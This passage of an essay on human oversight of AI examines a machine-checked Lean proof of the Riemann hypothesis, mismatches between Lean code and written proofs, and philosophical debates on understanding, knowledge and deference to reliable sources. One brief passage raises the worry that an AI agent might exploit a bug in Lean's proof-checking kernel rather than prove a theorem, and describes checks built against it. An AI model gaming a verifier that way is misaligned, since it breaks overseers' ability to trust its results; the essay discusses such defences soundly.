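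Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still be able to explain results produced by AI. They think heavy reliance on AI more readily weakens people's ability to challenge those results and to continue their work without the system. Their argument concerns science as a whole, but the developers' trouble finding errors is consistent with it.

### Few direct tests of overseers

As of 2026, few studies directly test whether overseers understand the answers they approve. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes close because it covered skills that people need to supervise AI-written code. But it tested general knowledge of the library, and participants did not have to decide whether a particular program was fit to use. *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, did involve such decisions, but it measured whether people found defects and how sure they were, not whether they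 understood the code.

In a direct test, people would first approve or reject an answer with the AI's explanation at hand, and rate how well they understood it. Later, without the AI, the same people would work on a changed version of the problem and evaluate an explanation into which the researchers had inserted a false reason. A comparison group would see the answer and the system's record but no explanation. If the explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding but not their later performance, it would have given them only the feeling of understanding. The oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose would cover part of this, but they have not yet been tried.

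## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians received a reliable answer to the Riemann hypothesis, one of their most famous questions, before anyone could explain that answer. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some that are easy to describe. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) explains that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

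For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is about 130 too high. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

which is about 550 for one million. Mathematicians can now use this bound without the "if", whether or not they know why the hypothesis is true.

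### The announcement and the checks

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of a paper, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. The code also proves the hypothesis for a family of related functions. Some news reports repeated as fact a joke that a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Three days later, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge admitted that it was a joke and said that his code was full of rubbish, though it compiled.

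*Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might bear on it. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation for the full problem. Few overseers could be better prepared, yet he wrote that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

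Experts usually take months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This time it took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported four findings:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
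2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof.

The Mathlib and Lean communities declared "full confidence" in the result. The Guardian reported that "Experts say the claim checks out", in a story quoted by Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

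Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled. A second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

This confidence depends on the checkers. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that has to approve every proof. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in it, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. An error would now have to get past several programs written by different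 people, at least one of which has been proved sound.

### A decomposition without gaps

A Lean proof resembles a decomposition in which someone has checked everything. The main theorem follows from a few smaller results, each of which follows from others, and so on down to the axioms. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, one step writes the numbers as 2j and 2k, and another shows that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). The kernel checks each step against fixed rules and checks that the steps fit together, without needing to process the whole argument at once.

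Lean prevents the kind of mistake made about the city's contract, where the definition of "Losses" was left out as answers were passed up. In Lean, a result about losses is tied to the exact definition. If a later step used the word in a wider sense, the code wouldn't compile.

The kernel also checks every step, not just a sample, so an obfuscated argument cannot hide a flaw in an unchecked step. A person who trusts the checkers can skip the steps and read only the statement of the theorem. Reading everything would be hopeless anyway. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) estimates that just reading 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days.

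### Reading the statement

The human overseer still has to know that the formal statement means what people intended. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis fits in a few lines. In words, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Even here, a reader could get a detail wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the formula would miss −2, a zero of the function that doesn't lie on the line, and the statement would be false.

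In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how the same convention can make a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If someone states this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, even though it can't be proved.

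So Lean exposes a mistake that makes a theorem false, at least if people try to prove it, but not one that makes the theorem too easy. Suppose the code for Fermat's theorem accidentally covered only cases where a and b are equal. The theorem would then be that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which a good student can prove in a few lines. The proof would compile, and someone who read only "verified in Lean" might think it established Fermat's theorem.

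How much a reader has to check depends on the definitions used in the statement. Mathlib already contained the ones needed for the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of the finite simple groups, where about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain definitions that matter to the statement. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

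Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one the paper advertises. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, while the code proves a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw a paper and its code together could easily assume that they matched.

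### When the explanation and the proof differ

An overseer might hope that a verified proof with a readable explanation would provide both certainty and understanding. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, seemed to offer this. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking a Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). OpenAI also published a 166-page paper.

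Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Lean proof with the written proof and found that the two contain different arguments. They don't dispute the theorem, which Lean has verified, but they argue that the verification doesn't extend to the written proof.

A simple experiment shows how this can happen. They gave an AI model a faulty proof that

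x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, and the original was as wrong as before.

The Navier–Stokes paper has a subtler mismatch. One of its estimates bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the result has, while the nearest estimate in the Lean code uses five. The Lean estimate is weaker, so it could be true even if the paper's were false. Elsewhere, the code derives a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say readers should scrutinize the written proof as they would any other, but they don't claim it is wrong.

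An overseer who trusts the answer could mistakenly extend that trust to the explanation. They could study the 166 pages, understand the argument, and assume that Lean has checked what they learned. An AI model could translate the Lean proof back into English, but someone would have to check that translation too.

### What mathematicians could explain

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no paper for readers to misread. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard, who told The Register a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The four questions about understanding help show what was missing.

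Rubinstein used three AI systems to produce a 265-page draft guide to the proof within two days. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for much of the rest. Someone who has mastered the guide can explain how the last part of the argument works, but not why the inequality holds.

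Number theorists can test whether someone understands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by asking which step would fail for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. Anyone who understands the proof should be able to answer. The function has a symmetry much like the zeta function's, but it lacks the zeta function's close connection with primes, and some of its zeros lie off the line. The proof's main inequality seems a likely place to look because it is about powers of primes, but guessing where the argument would break is still well short of seeing why.

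**Applying the reasons to a new case.** McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result depends on three published theorems. Because Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, the extension is good evidence that the method generalises but weaker evidence that any person understands it.

A 940-page proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. With these tools, they were very good at finding bad reasons, but it is less clear that an expert working alone would notice a false explanation of Alpöge's inequality, since so far there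 is little to compare it with.

### Four colours and a computer

Mathematicians had relied on computers for famous proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if no neighbouring countries may share a colour. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many to check comfortably by hand.

But people had designed the strategy. Suppose some map needs five colours, and consider the smallest one that does. That map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list. For each arrangement, the computer showed that a map containing it could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours. But the original map was already the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

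A mathematician who has never looked at the cases can answer several questions about this proof. The list of cases exists partly because countries on a flat map have fewer than six neighbours on average. On the surface of a ring doughnut, the average can reach six, so that part of the argument fails, and some maps there need seven colours. But nobody can easily say why every case works out.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that proofs relying on computer calculations were controversial at first. Mathematicians came to accept them partly by separating the calculations from the ideas, so that readers could study the ideas and rerun the calculations. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem among the results that have since been formalised. Alpöge's 17 million lines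 of code did not separate the important ideas from the routine steps.

Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but it follows a 1995 account of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Mathematicians had studied those ideas for three decades before a machine checked them.

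### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs need to be intelligible and shareable. In their view, mathematicians value a proof because it gives them reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Each of them can, in principle, go through the proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but say people can find these because they understand the arguments.

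The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said something similar a year earlier. When he was asked about a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he replied, according to Cutts, "I just don't care that that exists."

Cutts takes the other side, arguing that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable way to verify proofs has to accept this one, and that mathematics may come to resemble the natural sciences, where researchers rely on instruments. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres with extensive computer help, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. By that standard, a theorem that several independent checkers have accepted is about as good as a theorem can be.

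De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony is only partly right here. Nobody has to believe Alpöge or Claude, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checks, and dozens of people did. But most mathematicians will rely on those people's reports, and all mathematicians will rely on software. They can't become convinced just by considering the steps, which is what Easwaran asked of a transferable proof.

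"Empty" also seems too harsh. The answer makes conditional results like Schoenfeld's unconditional, and researchers now know that there is something to explain. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which hides its reasons, the Lean code contains all of them, though in a form that people can hardly use. One can agree that mathematicians don't yet have the kind of proof they want and still count the answer as progress. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage seems to hold both views, telling students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that understanding is the goal and also calling the result a new dawn for mathematics.

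Klowden and Tao had described the problem before the proof appeared. Experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell", meaning signs such as a clear strategy and a sense of which steps are difficult. These signs also help them guess whether a mistake could be repaired and whether the method would work elsewhere. Training a model only to satisfy a checker doesn't reward these signs, so the model might produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but offer little insight. Alpöge's remark about the rubbish in his code suggests a similar problem, although he also called one of the two ideas behind the approach "new and shocking".

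### Digesting the proof

In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for what he called proof digestion. According to McBurnett's summary, this includes explaining a proof, refereeing it, and eventually giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considered this last step the most valuable.

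Work to make the Riemann proof easier to understand began almost immediately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter version. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at Cutts's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | about 17 million | about 3,500 working days |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 | about 63 working days |
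| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 | about 16 working days |

A person could now read the whole proof in a few months, but understanding it would take much longer, and the shortest edition may not be the easiest to follow. Other people worked on explanations. Rubinstein followed his long guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument that links to the code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

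AI models did much of the writing, and Tao called their record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because they tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Their explanations also need checking because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, Lean has verified the code but not the prose. Adriazola's list of steps taken on trust is useful because it shows readers which steps they are accepting on the strength of the code without understanding them.

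Heidari and Mohseni propose that the scientific record label a finding "verified but not yet understood" until people can explain, defend and contest it. People could use the finding in the meantime, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. But explaining the finding would become a research priority.

The label suits the Riemann hypothesis well. It would let people accept the theorem without pretending that a successful check has explained it. Deciding when to remove the label would be harder, since understanding comes in degrees and no single mathematician may ever grasp every part. Heidari and Mohseni would be satisfied if people understood all the parts collectively. For example, one number theorist might know why the main inequality holds while another knows how the objects in it were found. In early December 2026, the available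 guides still relied on the code for important steps, so the first label was the right one.

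## Whether understanding has value beyond reliable answers

The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 gave mathematicians a reliable answer, but many of them immediately began trying to understand why the hypothesis is true. It isn't obvious what people gain by understanding a correct answer they can already use. Plato raised a similar question about knowledge.

### The road to Larissa

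In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a traveller who knows the way to Larissa with one who merely has a true opinion about it, and both get there. Meno suggests that the traveller with knowledge will always find the way, while the other will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always right will always find it too. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more than right opinion, a question philosophers now call the Meno problem.

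Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions are as good as knowledge while they last, but they tend to escape unless they are tied down by "an account of the reason why", in the translation Haslanger uses in *Text Analysis Presentation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead away from Larissa. A traveller who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence and turn back than one with only a true opinion.

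The official with the 1,000-page contract could be in the same position. Suppose the system correctly tells her that the builder would owe only $30 million after a flood. A colleague then shows her the clause about "all Losses", and she decides the system was wrong. If she had seen how the definition on page 40 limits that clause, she would have kept the right answer. But she would also have kept it if she had trusted the system more, though firm trust preserves false opinions just as well.

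### Good coffee from an unreliable machine

Many epistemologists define knowledge as true belief from a reliable source, a view called reliabilism. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, objected that this can't explain why knowledge is better than true belief. A good espresso tastes no better because it came from a reliable machine, and no worse because it came from an unreliable one. The argument runs as follows:

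1. A reliable source of beliefs is valuable only because it tends to produce true ones.
2. If something is valuable only as a means to a certain good, it adds no value where that good is already present.
3. A true belief already has the good in question, which is truth.
4. So a true belief from a reliable source is no better than the same true belief from an unreliable source.

Philosophers use the term "swamping problem" for the difficulty that, if a belief is already true, coming from a reliable source seems to add nothing to its value. Zagzebski thought the problem also affected theories that value a belief's source for something other than reliability. Good coffee tastes no better because the machine that made it is reliable, or because the machine is a valuable antique. She concluded that a belief is more like a person's act than a person's product. A good motive can make an act better,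 and in her view a love of truth can make a true belief better.

The second premise is open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts it should also accept that a means adds no value when the good it serves is absent. Good reasons would then add nothing to a true belief, which already has truth, or to a false one, which lacks it. It is hard to accept that good reasons never make a belief better.

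Other critics point out that an object's history can affect its value. People would value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact replica. A belief that someone reached through their own ability might likewise be worth more than the same belief reached by luck.

### An overseer whose answers are already correct

Suppose two laboratories each receive 100 correct answers about magnets from their own AI systems. One system is right 99 per cent of the time, and the other is right 60 per cent of the time but has been extraordinarily lucky. The magnets will work equally well in both laboratories. If understanding is valuable only as a means to correct answers, it adds no value in either laboratory, because both already have the correct answers.

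But the swamping argument compares answers stipulated to be true, and overseers can never take that for granted. Before building anything, they should expect about 99 of 100 answers to be correct from the first system and 60 from the second. So reliability matters a great deal when they choose a system, and so does any understanding that would help them spot its mistakes.

Understanding also helps with questions the system hasn't answered yet. The official who has grasped the definition of "Losses" can work out that the builder wouldn't pay for fares lost to a software error. But the argument applies again if the system would have answered that question correctly too. For the argument not to apply at all, understanding must have some value beyond producing more right answers.

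### Kvanvig's case for understanding

In his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Kvanvig asks whether knowledge is worth more than any of its parts. According to Riggs's review of the same name, Kvanvig accepts that true belief is valuable but argues that reliability adds nothing to its value. He thinks justification can add value if it consists in trying to get at the truth, since a motive can be good because of what it aims at, even when it is unlikely to succeed. He also thinks beliefs that come from intellectual virtues have extra value.

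Knowledge also has to exclude luck of the stopped-clock kind, and Kvanvig finds no extra value in any of the conditions philosophers have proposed for this. As they revise these conditions to handle more counterexamples, the conditions become more complicated, and it gets harder to see why anyone would want a belief to meet them. DePaul and Grimm sum up his view as the claim that part of knowledge has all the value of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that something can be valuable even if its definition is untidy.

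Kvanvig suggests that the word translated as "knowledge" in the *Meno* might be better translated as "understanding". He thinks understanding has a special value and can come about by luck. He imagines Swampman, a creature formed by chance when lightning strikes swamp gases, who happens to have a body of true information about a subject and to grasp how the pieces explain one another. Kvanvig thinks Swampman understands the subject, although his beliefs are true by far too much luck to count as knowledge.

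Understanding therefore escapes one objection to knowledge, but this doesn't show that understanding is valuable. Riggs finds the idea promising but calls Kvanvig's account of it sketchy. Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject with knowing single facts. Knowing a whole subject also requires seeing how one's beliefs about it fit together, so it may be worth just as much as understanding it. By her reasoning, we should compare an official who understands the contract with one who knows it thoroughly, rather than with one who knows only the sum the city would recover.

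### Achievements and who gets the credit

Pritchard, who treats understanding as an achievement, holds that achievements are worth having for their own sake. A success counts as an achievement only if it happens because of the person's ability. If one gust of wind blows a skilful archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer hits the target by luck.

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, doubts that understanding is always an achievement in this sense. Suppose your house burns down and the fire chief, after a careful investigation, tells you that faulty wiring caused the fire. You now understand why the house burned down, but the chief deserves most of the credit. If he had wrongly blamed a cigarette, you would have believed him just as readily.

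Perhaps the chief gets credit for the truth of the explanation and you get credit for grasping it, but the learner doesn't always deserve most of the credit for that either. In the *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy through a geometrical proof step by step, and Socrates may deserve more credit than the boy for the boy's grasp of it. Knowledge can also be an achievement, as when a detective identifies a murderer after months of work. Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* therefore looks for the special value in understanding a whole subject instead of in understanding why a single thing happened.

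If achievement were the main reason to want understanding, an overseer could be better off with a system that explained things badly than with one that explained them well. Bad explanations would give the accelerator engineer more obstacles to overcome, and so more to be proud of once she saw why electrons lose so much energy in a small ring. That sense of achievement is a reason to let students struggle with some problems, but a poor reason to make a laboratory's explanations harder to follow.

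### Curiosity, a better picture and control

Grimm considers other sources of value in his survey. He first narrows the comparison to understanding and knowledge of the same subject, such as understanding why your house burned down and merely knowing that faulty wiring was the cause. He does this because understanding something trivial, such as why a feather drifted left, may be worth less than knowing some momentous fact.

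One possible source of this value is satisfied curiosity, an idea Kvanvig (2013) develops in *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding*. People want to make sense of the world, and once it seems to make sense, they feel they can stop inquiring. Grimm calls the result subjective understanding, because someone can have it with a false picture of the world. A believer in astrology, for example, may find that the zodiac makes sense of everything. Grimm thinks the satisfaction has some value of its own but is rarely a good reason to stop looking, since people want to make sense of things correctly. It could lead an overseer to stop checking too early.

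A second possibility is that understanding gives the mind a more faithful picture of the world. A student who has memorised

F = ma

believes something true. One who grasps it can also see that if the mass doubles and the force stays the same, the acceleration halves. Grimm compares the first student to the Tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll, who keeps agreeing that a conclusion must follow from its premises but never sees that it does. He thinks that a mind that grasps such connections reflects the world more deeply.

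The third source is practical. Someone who knows how things depend on one another can better predict and control them. Grimm sees little reason to doubt that people value understanding for this reason, and more reason to doubt that they value the deeper picture for its own sake.

### A sceptical reply

The sceptic says that understanding is good only because of the true beliefs and successful actions it brings. The claim about true beliefs resembles veritism, which Pritchard defines in *Understanding and veritism* as the view that truth is the fundamental good in matters of belief and knowledge. On this view, other goods of this kind, including understanding, get their value from their connection with truth.

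Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm object with the example of a fire investigator who teaches an apprentice. The apprentice believes everything she is told but, unlike the investigator, can't interpret a complicated new fire scene. If both have the same beliefs and the investigator is still better off, true beliefs can't be all that matters.

Hu (2021) replies in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why* that the investigator and the apprentice don't have the same beliefs. The investigator believes that her picture of how fires spread is accurate. The apprentice has only a vague idea of what that picture contains, so she can at most half-believe that it is accurate. Hu borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and compares the apprentice to a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" without knowing much about what doctors do.

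Hu also denies that an accurate picture has value if nobody believes it. On this view, a mirror that reflects a room perfectly achieves nothing as an inquirer, and neither does a sceptic who reasons expertly with a true theory of fire but refuses to believe any of it.

Hu seems right about the mirror, but the apprentice lacks the investigator's belief because she doesn't grasp the connections that the investigator does. Anyone who wants her to have the belief has to help her grasp them first, so in practice veritists and their opponents would often teach an overseer the same things.

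They would also agree that human understanding has some value even when the system is perfect. If only the system holds the true beliefs, the person lacks them, and Hu allows that some truths, such as how the solar system works, are worth more than others, such as how many blades of grass are in a garden. Only someone who cares solely about successful action would say that the person is missing nothing.

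### Value to the overseer and value for oversight

Much of this debate is about what understanding is worth to the person who has it. Oversight, however, is meant to ensure that people build the right accelerator or train a model on accurate scores. The engineer gains something when she finally sees why electrons are a bad choice, but if the laboratory chose protons a month earlier, her understanding doesn't improve that choice. An official who refuses to let the builder's lawyers "tidy up" the definition of "Losses" protects $90 million for the city, even if she finds the definition dull and takes no pride in understanding it.

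The comparison with coffee fits scoring especially well, since a model learns from the scores and not from whatever the overseer understood.

The value of understanding for oversight also depends on how good the system is. Suppose an overseer spends 1,000 hours, at $100 an hour, studying the reasons for 1,000 answers, and would catch 60 per cent of the errors that other checks miss. Each of these errors would cost $50,000.

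| Errors that other checks miss | Expected saving | Cost of studying the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |

As the system improves, the practical benefit of studying every answer no longer justifies the effort, although the chance of catching a single very serious error could still justify it. The satisfaction of understanding, and any value understanding has for its own sake, stay the same.

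### Three reasons and a perfect oracle

Heidari and Mohseni ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers and keep doing science, and they give three reasons for wanting human understanding. Understanding is good in itself. It lets a community anticipate, find and correct failures, including those of the systems it relies on. It also lets a society govern itself, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

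Their argument assumes that AI is better than people at science, but not that it shares human values. They accept that the second reason would weigh less if AI systems were aligned and people could verify this, but they think the other two would weigh just as much.

The first reason still holds, but it doesn't require any particular person to understand. If a physicist outside the project understands the accelerator design, that good exists even if the overseer who approved the design doesn't understand it. This gives people a reason to go on studying physics even with a perfect oracle at hand, but it gives the oracle's overseer much less reason to delay an approval.

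The second reason would lose most of its force, since a perfect system makes no mistakes to catch. Part of it would remain, because people who had forgotten how to do the work would be helpless if they lost access to the system. People would also have needed a way to find out that the system was perfect. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI that is accurate now may not stay accurate in new areas or pursue human ends. Confirming that it will requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, and they think that, for now, such a check requires people who understand. A society might therefore need a lot of understanding before it could safely do with less.

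If every answer is right, self-government is a weaker reason to value understanding, because people lose nothing by being unable to correct an answer. But they still have to decide what they want. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they also hold that people form their values partly by deliberating, so a perfect prediction of what a community wants would leave out how it comes to want it.

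In the transit decision, a perfect system could tell residents how long each neighbourhood would wait for a train under each design and what each design would cost. Residents would still have to decide how much a shorter wait for some is worth to everyone who pays. For that they need to understand what each design would do and what they would give up by choosing it, but not why the engineering calculations are correct.

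Heidari and Mohseni's framework reflects this difference. They use the first two reasons to argue that the scientific community must be able to explain and contest its results, and the third to argue that people must choose the questions and decide what the findings mean. If a system were known to be perfect, the case for understanding the results themselves would rest mainly on the value of understanding for its own sake, which is the value Grimm found easiest to doubt.

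### Lives lost while people try to understand

If AI could find a cure years before human researchers, insisting on human-led science could lead to more deaths. Suppose a disease kills 12,000 people a year, and explaining how an AI-designed drug works would take two years. Withholding the drug until then would result in up to 24,000 deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni wouldn't withhold the drug. They first reply that the framework governs which findings count as understood, not which ones people may use. Doctors could prescribe the drug once clinical trials had shown that it works, while researchers tried to explain it. Doctors already prescribe lithium, though nobody fully understands how it works. This reply is strongest where people can test a result without understanding it. It is weaker for a city choosing between two transit systems, because the city can't run a trial of both first.

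Defenders of understanding also reply that using something nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme, they argue, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on. These replies are stronger for a power grid than for a single drug that doctors can stop prescribing.

Heidari and Mohseni admit that some of the drawback remains, because researchers explaining a drug that works aren't looking for the next one. If 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers study why existing drugs work, 70 are left to look for new ones. People who care only about the number of cures would accept this only if the 30 eventually speed up the search or prevent enough harm. Others might accept it because they also value understanding for itself.

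Heidari and Mohseni would even let researchers hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI when a faster result would save many lives. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives must approve the choice democratically. Researchers must also disclose what they skipped and prioritize the results for later explanation. People would still choose the goals and decide how to use the results.

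The democratic decision could itself do harm by delaying the research. If an outbreak kills 1,000 people a week, a six-week consultation before the research begins could lead to 6,000 more deaths. A legislature could avoid most of that delay by agreeing on the rules for such emergencies in advance.

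## When an overseer may defer and what they must still understand

An overseer who must act on an answer before anyone can explain it has to defer, accepting the answer because its source is reliable. Zagzebski denies that people can gain understanding just by being told something, but she thinks deferring is often the most rational way to form a belief. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that if someone else is more likely than you to get a question right, you should let their judgment replace yours.

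### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski's central principle, which she calls preemption, is that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your own reasons on that question and is not "simply added to them". In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Baril notes that even a thermometer or a GPS can be an authority in this sense. For example, a nurse who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer uses that reading instead of averaging it with a guess from touching the patient's forehead.

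The main argument for preemption goes back to the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions about magnets correctly, an overseer answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 320 times, with the system right in 285 of those cases and the overseer in 35. An overseer who always defers gets 950 answers right, while one who follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements gets 825.

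Preemption doesn't require anyone to forget what they know. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explains that the replaced reasons still support beliefs on matters outside the authority's scope. People can also stop treating someone as an authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a previously sensible doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. You have to know roughly how many pills are normal to see that something has gone wrong. So even a person who defers completely needs some understanding of the subject, or they will accept any answer.

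### Reliability without anyone to trust

Scientists defer to one another constantly. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that this works because they trust people who can take responsibility for what they do. An AI system can't take responsibility, and its workings may be hidden from everyone, so Koskinen calls reliance on it blind.

Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* that relying on a system in this way requires that it be reliable, not that people trust it. Researchers must have shown by experiment that the system is reliable in the context where people use it, and others must be able to trust those researchers to have tested it properly. In Ortmann's example, a biologist can use a prediction from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, without anyone understanding everything the network learned in training.

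A nurse is right to rely on a thermometer even though it has no expertise. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. That may be true, but it doesn't by itself make an overseer wrong to rely on them.

A more troubling objection concerns people who can't check individual answers. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* describes a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is usually right, but it could malfunction without the doctor noticing, and a mistake could be very harmful. The paper concludes that even when the prediction is true, the doctor is too lucky to count as knowing it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) is more permissive, holding that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though many of its predictions go untested and it doesn't reveal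 the principles behind them.

How often the system malfunctions and whether anyone would notice matter more to the patient. A hospital could reduce the risk by testing the system every morning on old cases with known outcomes, even if no doctor understood its predictions any better.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They answer Ortmann by arguing that science also aims at understanding, and that deferring to a human expert keeps understanding within the community because others can question the expert and learn from the reply. If nobody understands an AI system's answer, the community has no one to question. This is a good reason for a scientific community to keep working on the answer, but it doesn't show that an individual doctor treating a patient should ignore a well-tested prediction.

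### Weighing the answer with other evidence

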